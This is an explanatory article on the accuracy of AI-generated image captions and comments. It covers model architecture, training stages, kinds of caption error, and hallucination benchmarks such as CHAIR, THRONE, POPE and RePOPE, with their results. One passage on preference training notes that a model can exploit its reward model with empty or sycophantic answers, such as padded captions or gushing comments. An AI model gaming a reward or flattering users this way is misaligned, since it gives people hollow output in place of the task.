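# How reliable are AI-generated image captions and automated comments?

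## How do machines caption images and write comments, and what counts as an error?

Image captioning software writes text that describes an image. These captions can range from one sentence to several paragraphs. Alt text is a caption that a web page attaches to an image so that a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud, can describe the image to a blind user. Closely related software writes automated comments, which are replies or remarks on a post that are either posted directly or suggested for a person to send. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can do both jobs. Their sentences are usually fluent whether or not they are accurate, so a reader who cannot see the image has little basis for judging whether a caption is right.

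Early captioning systems joined a network that extracted visual features to a second network that wrote words in order, and engineers built each system for one task on a fairly small dataset (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). Current models start from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and add a component that processes images.

### From photograph to sentence

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first component, the image encoder, typically cuts this grid into square patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) by multiplying the pixel values by a learned matrix, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the picture. Further layers use self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted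 sum of information from all the others. Brown pixels may belong to a dog's ear or a leather bag, and the surrounding patches help to distinguish the two. Smaller patches keep finer detail, Vo notes, but they lengthen the sequence and require more computation. Larger patches may lose small lettering.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors of a different length that represent pieces of text. A connector, often a small two-layer neural network, converts the image vectors into vectors the language model can use. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the system then places the converted vectors before those for the user's instruction, and the language model processes them all as a single sequence.

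Connectors differ in how much they pass on. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares the connectors of three models. The open model LLaVA keeps one vector per patch, Qwen2.5-VL merges four neighbouring patches into one, and Idefics2 condenses the image into a fixed-size representation. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-by-two merging, which would shrink the 196 vectors above to 49. To preserve more detail, Qwen3-VL also has extra connectors that carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model.

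The language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it scores every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, as in the equations of *Vision Inference Former* (2026). The program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end. It can always pick the most probable token (greedy choice) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Under sampling, the same photograph may get a different caption on each run.

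The probability of a whole caption is therefore a product:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n \mid \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{x}) = P(w_1 \mid \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{x}) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1, \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{x}) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1}, \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{x})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the caption's $n$ tokens in order, $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the image vectors, and $\mathbf{x}$ stands for the instruction, which Vo leaves implicit. The bar means "given". Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given the image, the instruction and every token before it. If a model gives "a" a probability of 0.5, then "dog" 0.4, then "sleeps" 0.1, the words "a dog sleeps" have a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. This number measures how expected the wording is given the picture, not how likely it is that a dog is asleep, so a false caption in stock phrasing can score higher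 than a true one in unusual words.

Without $\mathbf{v}$, the model can still predict the next words from the text alone. After "a woman holds a cup of", the tokens "coffee" and "tea" are likely with any photograph or with none. This expectation is the model's language prior. Grounding is the degree to which the output depends on what the image shows. If the cup is full of pencils, a well-grounded model shifts its probability to "pencils". The prior is useful because it supplies the grammar and most cups of something do hold a drink, but it also makes wrong captions plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relied on this when they built *DetailVerifyBench*, a test for error-finding software. They had one language model plant false details in correct captions and a second search for them using only the text, then kept the errors that the second model missed. Blind people who read alt text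 are in much the same position as the second model, because they can't check the text against the image.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers seldom train all three components from scratch. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the encoder usually has weights from earlier training, and only the connector starts with new weights for each language model. Many encoders were trained on pairs of images and captions with a contrastive method, which pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The language model has already been trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token.

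Joint pretraining on image-text pairs then teaches the components to work together. For each training caption, the developers compute the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, add these up, and adjust the weights to lower the sum. Only text tokens enter this sum, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, so the model never has to predict the image. The visual components therefore improve only in ways that make the text more predictable, and a detail that captions rarely mention contributes very little. The sum also does not distinguish between a false word and an unusual synonym, because it depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

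Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition data, with the other two components frozen. They then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens of mixed text and image material, and continued with longer and longer inputs. Web captions are often thin, so the developers used an earlier Qwen model to rewrite the original text as fuller descriptions of objects, layout and context. Qwen3-VL therefore learned captioning partly from another model's output.

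A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good responses, such as "describe this picture for someone who cannot see it" followed by a suitable description. The training objective, given in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025), stays the same, and only the data change. For Qwen3-VL, this stage used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text without images.

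Preference training comes next and works from comparisons. People, or models standing in for them, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict the choice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which $r$ is the score that the reward model assigns, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_w))}{\exp(r(x,y_w)) + \exp(r(x,y_l))}$$

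Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, warns that a model can learn to exploit the reward model with answers that are correct in form but empty or sycophantic. Such a model might pad its captions or write gushing comments on holiday photographs.

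Commercial developers describe the same sequence in less detail. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, which accepts text and images, on large, diverse datasets and then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which it has seen no training text or images. For Claude Fable 5, that date is January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Developers mostly leave a released model unchanged until the next release because, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, training it further is often impractical and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new data damage what the model learned earlier.

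The training cutoff date is approximate. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but its knowledge was most extensive and reliable only through January of that year. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends. Some developers' dates cover only pretraining, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) observes, while preference data from later months adds a little newer information. A system that can search the web adds new text to $\mathbf{x}$, but the probabilities it uses to process that text still come from the old training.

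### The same machinery, a different aim

A comment generator can use every component described so far. The image vectors stay the same, but $\mathbf{x}$ also includes the words of the post, an instruction such as "suggest a friendly response", and perhaps the earlier replies.

Captions and comments are judged by different standards. A caption should be true and useful, and *CaptionQA* (2025) measures usefulness by how well a caption can stand in for the image. When Wang and colleagues commissioned captions, they asked for verifiable visual facts and excluded impressions of mood. A comment often expresses only a mood. "What a view!" contains almost nothing to check, yet it may be welcome from a friend, odd from a bank, and cruel under a photograph of a flooded street. A comment has to suit the speaker, the audience and the moment as well as the picture, and the picture may not reveal any of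 the first three. Its register, meaning its level of formality, tone and vocabulary, also has to suit the setting and audience.

A scheme for grading captions can therefore mislead when it is applied to comments. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training captioning models, classes a false assertion as major, a missing secondary detail as medium, and a fault of style or tone as minor. That order seems sensible for alt text, but in a comment tone can matter more than accuracy, because a mourner who receives a cheerful remark will hardly care that it described the flowers correctly.

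### The kinds of error, marked in one picture

Suppose that the owner of a café posts a photograph with the words "Thank you, everyone". Two women sit on a green bench outside the café, and one of them holds a folded apron. A brown dog lies under the bench. A sign in the window reads "Closing Saturday". Software produces this caption, with the faulty words in italics:

> *Three* women sit on a *red* bench outside a café, with *two cups of coffee* between them and a brown dog *on* the bench. A sign in the window reads "*Opening* Saturday".

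The town library follows the café's account, and the software suggests that the library reply:

> *OMG bestie*, your café is *on fleek*! See you at the *grand opening*!

| Faulty words | What the photograph or the occasion calls for | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "two cups of coffee" | There are no cups | Absent object (object hallucination) |
| "red" | The bench is green | Wrong attribute |
| "Three" | There are two women | Wrong count |
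| "on" | The dog is under the bench | Wrong relation |
| "Opening" | The sign reads "Closing" | Wrong written text |
| (none) | One woman holds a folded apron | Omission |
| "OMG bestie" | A public library is addressing a business owner at a farewell | Wrong register |
| "on fleek" | The phrase was fashionable in the mid-2010s | Dated slang |
| "grand opening" | The café is closing | Wrong written text, repeated in the comment |

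Omissions are hard to count because there is no wrong word to mark. *ZINA* (2025) has its annotators click on each wrong word in a caption, so they would have nothing to click on for the missing apron. *AGIC* (2025) does count omissions, which it defines as failures to mention relevant elements that are clearly visible. Whether an omission counts therefore depends on what is relevant. The caption also leaves out the pavement, which doesn't matter, but the apron suggests that one of the women works there. Some omissions are correct, and the checklist in *CaptionQA* includes properly leaving out objects that are likely in a scene but absent from it, such as the coffee here.

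A vague caption can also count as an error. Under the rules of *ClaimDiff-RL*, "a red or green bench" would be an error because the picture shows the colour clearly. The rules allow an ambiguous caption only where the image itself is ambiguous.

Researchers classify caption errors differently. *ZINA* treats the misplaced dog as a spatial-relation error, but *HalDec-Bench* (2026) has a separate class for objects in the wrong location and uses "relation" for errors such as putting a man on a horse's back when he is standing beside it. *HalDec-Bench* also classes a dog called a cat as an "object" error, along with other incorrect nouns. Strictly, object hallucination means saying that an object is in an image when it is not. The mistaken cat fits that definition, but it differs from coffee cups that correspond to nothing in the picture. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying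 Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, add wrong places and mistaken identities of people. These differences make counts of a single kind of error hard to compare across tests.

### When the input differs from the training data

"On fleek" was once a compliment, but readers now take it differently, and a model trained on a lot of text with the older usage may still produce it as current. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$, where each $p$ describes how probable different examples are.

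*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the kind of input changes but the correct answer stays the same. In the paper's example, the training photographs show dogs in front of grass, and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A model that had come to rely on the grass to recognize dogs can't do so here. In semantic shift, the correct interpretation changes, although the input may be identical. For example, a model whose training text used "sick" only for illness would mistake the comment "that was sick" under a skateboarding video for a complaint rather than praise.

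For models that take both images and text, Oh and colleagues distinguish a visual shift, a text shift and a joint shift, in which both change and the relation between them may change too. They measure these shifts against the instruction-tuning data, but a photograph unlike anything in that data may still resemble thousands in the pretraining data. Outsiders can rarely check this for a commercial model, because the training mix is proprietary. Dates help a little, because anything made after the training cutoff is certainly new to the model. Even so, a new photograph of a dog will probably resemble many old ones, while a newly coined word may resemble nothing in the training data.

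## How often do captions name objects that are not there?

Researchers have counted object hallucinations since at least 2018, when captioning systems wrote one short sentence per picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested 13 versions of seven such systems on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Each photograph has several human-written captions and is labeled for 80 kinds of object. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the generated captions named at least one object that was not in the picture.

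These errors were easy to overlook because developers graded captions by their similarity to human ones. CIDEr, a popular score, compares words and short phrases. METEOR and SPICE combine how much of the generated caption matches the human captions with how much of the human captions it covers. A wrong word lowers all three scores, but a caption can make up the loss by getting enough other words right. For a photograph without a bench, one system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" and scored 0.87 on CIDEr. Another system's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54.

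Rohrbach and colleagues also blocked one system, TopDown, from naming absent objects. For a photograph of a bed, "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" became "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". This change nearly doubled the caption's SPICE score but lowered its CIDEr score by a quarter. Training a system directly for a high CIDEr score could therefore make it less accurate. In TopDown, this training raised CIDEr by 9%, but it also raised the share of captions naming an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%. The researchers compared five systems with and without this training. The share of captions naming absent objects rose in three, fell slightly in one, and stayed the same in one.

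Errors also rose when the test photographs differed from the training data. When the pairs of objects in the test captions had never appeared together in the training captions, TopDown's share of faulty captions rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. When the training data left out certain objects altogether, the share reached 12.1%. Neural Baby Talk did better with the new pairs than with the familiar ones, but its object detector had already processed the test photographs during training, so that comparison isn't fair.

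### Counting wrong mentions and wrong captions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the measure from the 2018 study, is still in common use. A program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to the 80 kinds of object. "Player" becomes "person", and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions include it. Both are necessary because human captions leave out many objects that the labels include, and the labels leave out some objects that people name. For example, the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables".

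CHAIR consists of two numbers, one per object mention and one per caption:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The subscripts stand for "instance" and "sentence", since a caption in 2018 was a single sentence.

The faulty café caption from earlier has five mentions of objects: women, a bench, cups, a dog and the bench again. Only the cups are absent from the picture, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5, or 20%. The errors in colour, number and position don't count, because the bench, the women and the dog are all in the picture. The misread sign doesn't count either, because shop signs are not among the 80 kinds of object. Suppose the same software captions two more photographs correctly, with two mentions in one caption and three in the other.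 Over all three captions, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/10, or 10%, and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/3, or 33%.

### Longer captions, more chances to be wrong

The two numbers move apart as captions get longer. If each mention is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ mentions in a caption are right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

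$$P(\text{at least one absent object}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.07$, a caption with three mentions contains an error 20% of the time, and a caption with ten mentions contains one 52% of the time. The difference comes only from the number of mentions, since the model is equally good at recognising objects in both cases.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) found a similar gap in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, they had it describe 500 COCO images in detail, with a limit of 140 tokens. Of its object mentions, 13.0% were wrong, but 47.8% of its captions contained at least one wrong mention. In a related analysis of 500 captions from the same model, they found about 3,000 object mentions, or six per caption. With six independent mentions, the formula predicts errors in 57% of captions,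 somewhat more than they observed. One likely reason is that errors occur together, for example when a caption mentions the same imaginary car twice. Captions also differ in how many objects they mention, which lowers the share with errors for a given average number of mentions.

The figures above come from greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. When it instead drew at random from the more probable tokens, the rates rose to 17.8% of mentions and 56.6% of captions.

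Longer captions may also have a higher error rate per mention. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports more hallucination in long captions than in short ones from two older open models, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between a system's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but the sentences in their study averaged only about nine words. They did notice that absent objects tended to appear towards the end of a sentence.

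A developer can therefore lower the per-caption score just by making captions shorter. To guard against this, Jana and colleagues also report recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the captions mention. SPIN, one of the correction methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5, cut the share of captions with an error from 47.8% to 43.2%, but recall also fell, from 78.9% to 73.7%, and the share of wrong mentions rose from 13.0% to 14.4%. Another precaution is to fix the length in advance, as in *VIGOR* (2026), which gives separate CHAIR scores for output lengths of 64 and 512 tokens.

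### Objects outside the list

CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object. Lighthouses are not among them, so it can't detect when a caption names a lighthouse that isn't there. In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) introduced OpenCHAIR to remove this limit. According to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), OpenCHAIR uses synthetic images from a text-to-image model, with captions that cover a much wider variety of objects. To check a new caption, a program extracts the concrete objects it mentions, and a language model classifies each one as hallucinated or not.

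The judging model can also answer that it is uncertain. In the formula that *AdaIAT* (2026) gives, the score leaves these cases out:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{hallucinated objects} + \text{real objects}}$$

If the judge marks 3 objects as hallucinated, 12 as real and 5 as uncertain, the score is 3/15, or 20%. The true rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all five uncertain objects are real, to 40%, if none are. Two judges can therefore give the same captions quite different scores if one is more cautious.

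*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract the objects from a caption, then pairs them with objects from human captions and an automatic object detector so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. An object with no close match is probably a hallucination. ALOHa correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of COCO captions that people had checked for errors. It identified 30.8% more on nocaps, a collection that includes many objects outside COCO's 80 kinds. A captioning model with a low CHAIR score may therefore still make many errors on pictures that contain less common objects.

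CHAIR can also wrongly flag hallucinations in longer, freer answers. A model describing a fruit shop with nobody in the picture may write that the display looks inviting to customers. CHAIR matches "customers" to "person" and records a hallucination, although the caption never says a customer is there. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the word matching with language models that judge what a description implies. Each captioning model described 5,000 COCO images in detail. Three language models then read each description, without the image, and answered whether it implied that each of 80 kinds of object, such as a person or a banana, was there. Each language model answered three wordings of the question, and an answer counted only if all nine agreed. In a comparison with human judgements, 96% of the hallucinations that THRONE flagged were real, against 91% for CHAIR.

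Kaul and colleagues also wanted to stop models from scoring well by naming almost nothing. Under CHAIR, a model could write "A natural scene" for every image but one, name a single object correctly there, and get a perfect score. THRONE therefore combines recall, $R$, with precision, $P$, the share of named objects that are really in the picture:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times P \times R}{0.25 \times P + R}$$

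This formula gives precision more weight than recall. MiniGPT-4, with 79.9% precision and 61.8% recall, scores 75.5. InstructBLIP scores slightly higher, at 76.1, because its 71.9% recall makes up for its lower precision of 77.2%.

The best of the study's 11 open models had a precision of 84.4%, averaged over the 80 kinds of object, so roughly one in six of the objects it named was absent. LLaVA-1.5 reached 69.9%. In most errors, the model invented an object rather than confusing two similar ones, such as a squash racket and a tennis racket. Precision fell for every model on Objects365, a collection that labels more kinds of object and that these models had not trained on. LLaVA-1.5's dropped to 53.9%. Some of the decline may come from unfamiliar pictures, but a longer list of objects also gives a caption more ways to be wrong. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, apart from one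 outlier.

### Rates in newer open models

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with four newer open models. Each model described 2,000 random COCO images in detail, using greedy decoding and a limit of 128 tokens. A program found every mention of COCO's 80 object categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each caption without the image and judged whether it claimed that the object was there. The researchers set aside mentions that made no such claim, which they called non-assertive, such as the people in "a bench for people to sit on". Two people checked a sample of 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time. For the asserted mentions, the researchers used COCO's labels to decide whether the object was in the picture.

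| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Asserted mentions that were wrong | 95% confidence interval | Non-assertive share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7) | 28.2% | 26.9–29.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3) | 8.9% | 8.0–9.9% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3 (8) | 7.0% | 6.2–7.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7) | 6.6% | 5.7–7.5% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 (8) | 5.7% | 4.9–6.5% | 4.4% |

The four newer models name absent objects between a fifth and a third as often as LLaVA-1.5. This is good evidence of real improvement because all five models described COCO images under the same instructions. The differences among the four are less certain, since several of their intervals overlap. COCO's labels miss some objects, so a few of the objects counted as errors are actually in the images. Such cases probably make up a larger share of the newer models' counted errors, because those models make fewer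 real ones.

Even these lower rates add up over a whole caption. If a caption has five asserted mentions and errors are independent, the formula above gives a 25% chance of at least one absent object for LLaVA-OneVision-2, and 37% for the smaller Qwen model. The real figures are probably somewhat lower, because errors tend to occur together. Still, a blind reader should expect a page of ten such captions to mention several objects that are not there.

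Error rates from different studies can't safely be compared. Jana and colleagues found that 13.0% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions were wrong, Hsu and colleagues 28.2%, and Kaul and colleagues about 32% of the objects it named, although all three used COCO images. CHAIR, the measure Jana and colleagues used, also counts an object as present if the human captions mention it, but this explains little of the gap, because CHAIR flagged 92% of the LLaVA-1.5 hallucinations in the collection that Hsu and colleagues built. Repetition may explain more of the difference from THRONE, the measure Kaul and colleagues used, which counts each kind of object once per caption. If a caption correctly mentions people five times and invents one car, the error rate is one in six under CHAIR and one in two under THRONE. The studies also used different word lists and differently worded instructions.

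It is hard to tell from $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ scores whether captioning has improved since 2018. The best system that year scored 5.4%, close to the 5.7% of LLaVA-OneVision-2. But the 2018 system wrote a single short sentence about the most obvious things in a picture, while LLaVA-OneVision-2 writes a detailed description, which means naming smaller objects that are harder to identify.

### Commercial models and several images at once

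Hsu and colleagues tested no closed models, so their rates don't show how often the commercial systems behind many captioning services invent objects. Some evidence on two such systems comes from *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues), presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. Its test, MIOH, gave 29 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3,484 multiple-choice questions about sets of images. The questions cover the presence, number, attributes and position of objects. Some require the model to combine information from all the images ("Is there at least one surfboard in any of these images?"), and others to compare two images or find the one that fits a description.

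To make some questions harder, the researchers chose pictures where the setting suggests an object that is absent, such as a kitchen without a frying pan, and pictures where the object is present but small or partly hidden. They also increased the number of images to eight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the questions about whether an object is present.

| | Easy questions | Misleading setting | Small or hidden object | Eight images |
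|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of all models | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 |

Misleading settings most resemble the usual concern about captions, and they hardly affected the two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Small objects lowered GPT-5's accuracy more, but the typical mistake there is missing an object rather than inventing one. Both models did much worse with eight images. Across all four kinds of question, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% correctly and GPT-5 63.1%, compared with 49.1% for the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and 36.1% on average. Counting was the hardest task, with an average of 25.4%, about the level of random guessing.

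A model that answers 63% of MIOH's questions correctly does not invent 37% of the objects in its captions. Many of the questions are hard for reasons that never come up when a model describes one photograph, and each question requires the model to answer about a particular object that a caption could leave out. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the results may understate what their successors can do.

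Min and colleagues asked models whether an object was in any of a set of images, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Every model they compared was more accurate with the second method. Both methods used the same images, so the difficulty of the images does not explain the difference. Software that describes a photo album may therefore make fewer mistakes about which objects are present if it processes the photos one at a time.

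## How far can the tests be trusted?

CHAIR and THRONE rely on software to work out which objects a free-form caption claims are in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which avoids this step by asking the model questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" A program then only has to read a yes or a no.

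### Yes-or-no questions

POPE has six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs. Three are about objects that COCO's labels list for the photograph, and three are about objects that the labels don't list. The test's three versions differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them from all 80 kinds of object in COCO. The popular version uses the kinds most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the picture. For the café photograph, the absent objects might be a giraffe, a car and a handbag, respectively.

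The harder versions of POPE target objects that models tend to invent. When Li and colleagues had four models caption COCO images, about half of the invented objects were among the ten most common kinds. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested on POPE, answered 88.7% of questions correctly on the random version, 81.4% on the popular version and 74.4% on the adversarial one. It recognised about 93% of the present objects in all three versions, so its accuracy fell almost entirely because it said yes to more absent ones.

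A model can also say yes out of habit. Suppose four models answer six questions about the café photograph, three about things that are there (a person, a bench, a dog) and three about things that are not (a chair, a car, a handbag). POPE's main score, $F_1$, gives equal weight to precision, $P$ (here the share of yes answers that are right), and recall, $R$ (the share of present objects that get a yes):

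$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to everything | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| No to everything | 50% | none | 0% | 0% |
| Yes to all three present objects and one absent one | 83% | 75% | 100% | 86% |
| Yes to two present objects and no absent ones | 83% | 100% | 67% | 80% |

A model that always answers yes has perfect recall and an $F_1$ of 67% on POPE without using the picture. Its accuracy is only 50% because half of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the picture. If five of every six questions were about objects that are present, its accuracy would be 83%. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds a second test with one present and three absent objects per image. A model that always answered no would be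 right 75% of the time on that test.

The last two models in the table make one mistake each, but the one that reports an object that isn't there gets the higher $F_1$. $F_1$ therefore favors models with a slight bias toward answering yes.

Three of the five models in the 2023 study behaved much like the first row. LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT said yes to between 95% and 100% of the questions, and their $F_1$ scores all fell between 66.7% and 68.7%. This weakens one of the arguments for POPE, that its results depend less on wording than CHAIR's do. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA, and its $F_1$ hardly changed. Under CHAIR, its share of wrong mentions ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of a request for a caption. But a model that nearly always says yes will score about 67% on POPE however the question is worded.

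Their comparison of answers with captions is better evidence. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five. MiniGPT-4 answered yes for 93% of the objects in its captions, and InstructBLIP answered yes for all of the objects in its own. But a model may also answer yes for an object that it would never include in a caption, and the comparison doesn't cover that case.

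### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible, or a matter of definition.

When the official answer was yes, 9.3% of the questions were about objects that are not in the picture, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In COCO, a scooter was labelled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Questions with the official answer no were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The original labellers had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

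In the random version, the test's own answer was wrong for 0.3% of the "no" questions and ambiguous for 1.3%. In the adversarial version, the figures were 2.2% and 7.3%. This is to be expected, because the adversarial version asks about objects that usually accompany the others in the picture, and these are more likely to be present unnoticed. The answers are therefore least reliable for the questions that best expose a model's guesses.

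Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table shows five of them, with scores averaged over the three versions.

| Model | Yes answers on POPE | $F_1$ on POPE (rank) | $F_1$ on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
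| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Models that answered "yes" less often rose in the ranking, because the old labels had marked many of their correct "no" answers as mistakes. InternVL2.5-78B had 254 wrong "no" answers under the old labels and about 78 under the new ones. The old ranking was also fragile because only 4.4 points separated the first model from the last, a small gap compared with a 9% error rate in half the old labels.

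Correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of wrong yes answers for most models on the random version, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B. Many of these models had said yes to objects that were not there, and the original labels had wrongly listed those objects as present. Neuhaus and Hein therefore question how reliably the random version can measure this kind of error, and suggest that its questions about absent objects have become too easy. The corrected labels do little to make the test harder, since many models get over 90% of the questions right for both present and absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein recommend using harder tests alongside POPE.

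As models improve, faulty labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a faster way for models to inspect images. Of the answers its system gave after a single look, 234 were wrong by POPE's labels. Under the new labels, 137 of those are right, 41 are excluded as ambiguous, and 56, about a quarter, are still wrong.

### Mentions that claim nothing

The caption measures CHAIR and THRONE also rely on COCO, so they share the problem of faulty labels. Unlike POPE, they can also count non-assertive mentions, which name an object without claiming that it is there, as errors. To find out how often this happens, Hsu and colleagues built NAME-Bench, a collection of 25,497 object mentions from captions by the five open models whose error rates the previous section compared.

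A mention is a hallucination only when it makes a claim about an object that is absent from the image. Whether it makes a claim depends only on the text, and whether the object is present depends only on the image, so the two are independent. Hsu and colleagues sort non-assertive mentions, which make no claim, into four kinds. The table shows the share of each kind that the two measures count as hallucinations, as a range across the five models.

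| Kind | Example | CHAIR | THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | "a painting of a ship" | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | 30–68% | 0–14% |

Overall, each measure counts about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. CHAIR does not flag the others, mainly because the picture also contains an object of the same kind. THRONE's language models recognise plain denials, but they often treat a painted ship as a real one. The THRONE figures here use a majority vote among its nine answers. THRONE normally requires all nine to agree, which leaves 61% of the newer models' non-assertive mentions unscored and still counts 46% of the rest as hallucinations. Using a stronger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the share only to 41%.

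GPT-4o made the labels, and two people checked a sample of them. The two agreed with each other on 91.8% of the mentions, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4o. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. When they agreed with GPT-4o that a mention was non-assertive, they also chose the same kind in 99% of denials but only 83% of hedges. The researchers dropped about 45% of the candidates because they were compounds such as "hot dog" or fitted none of the four kinds, so the benchmark contains the clearer cases.

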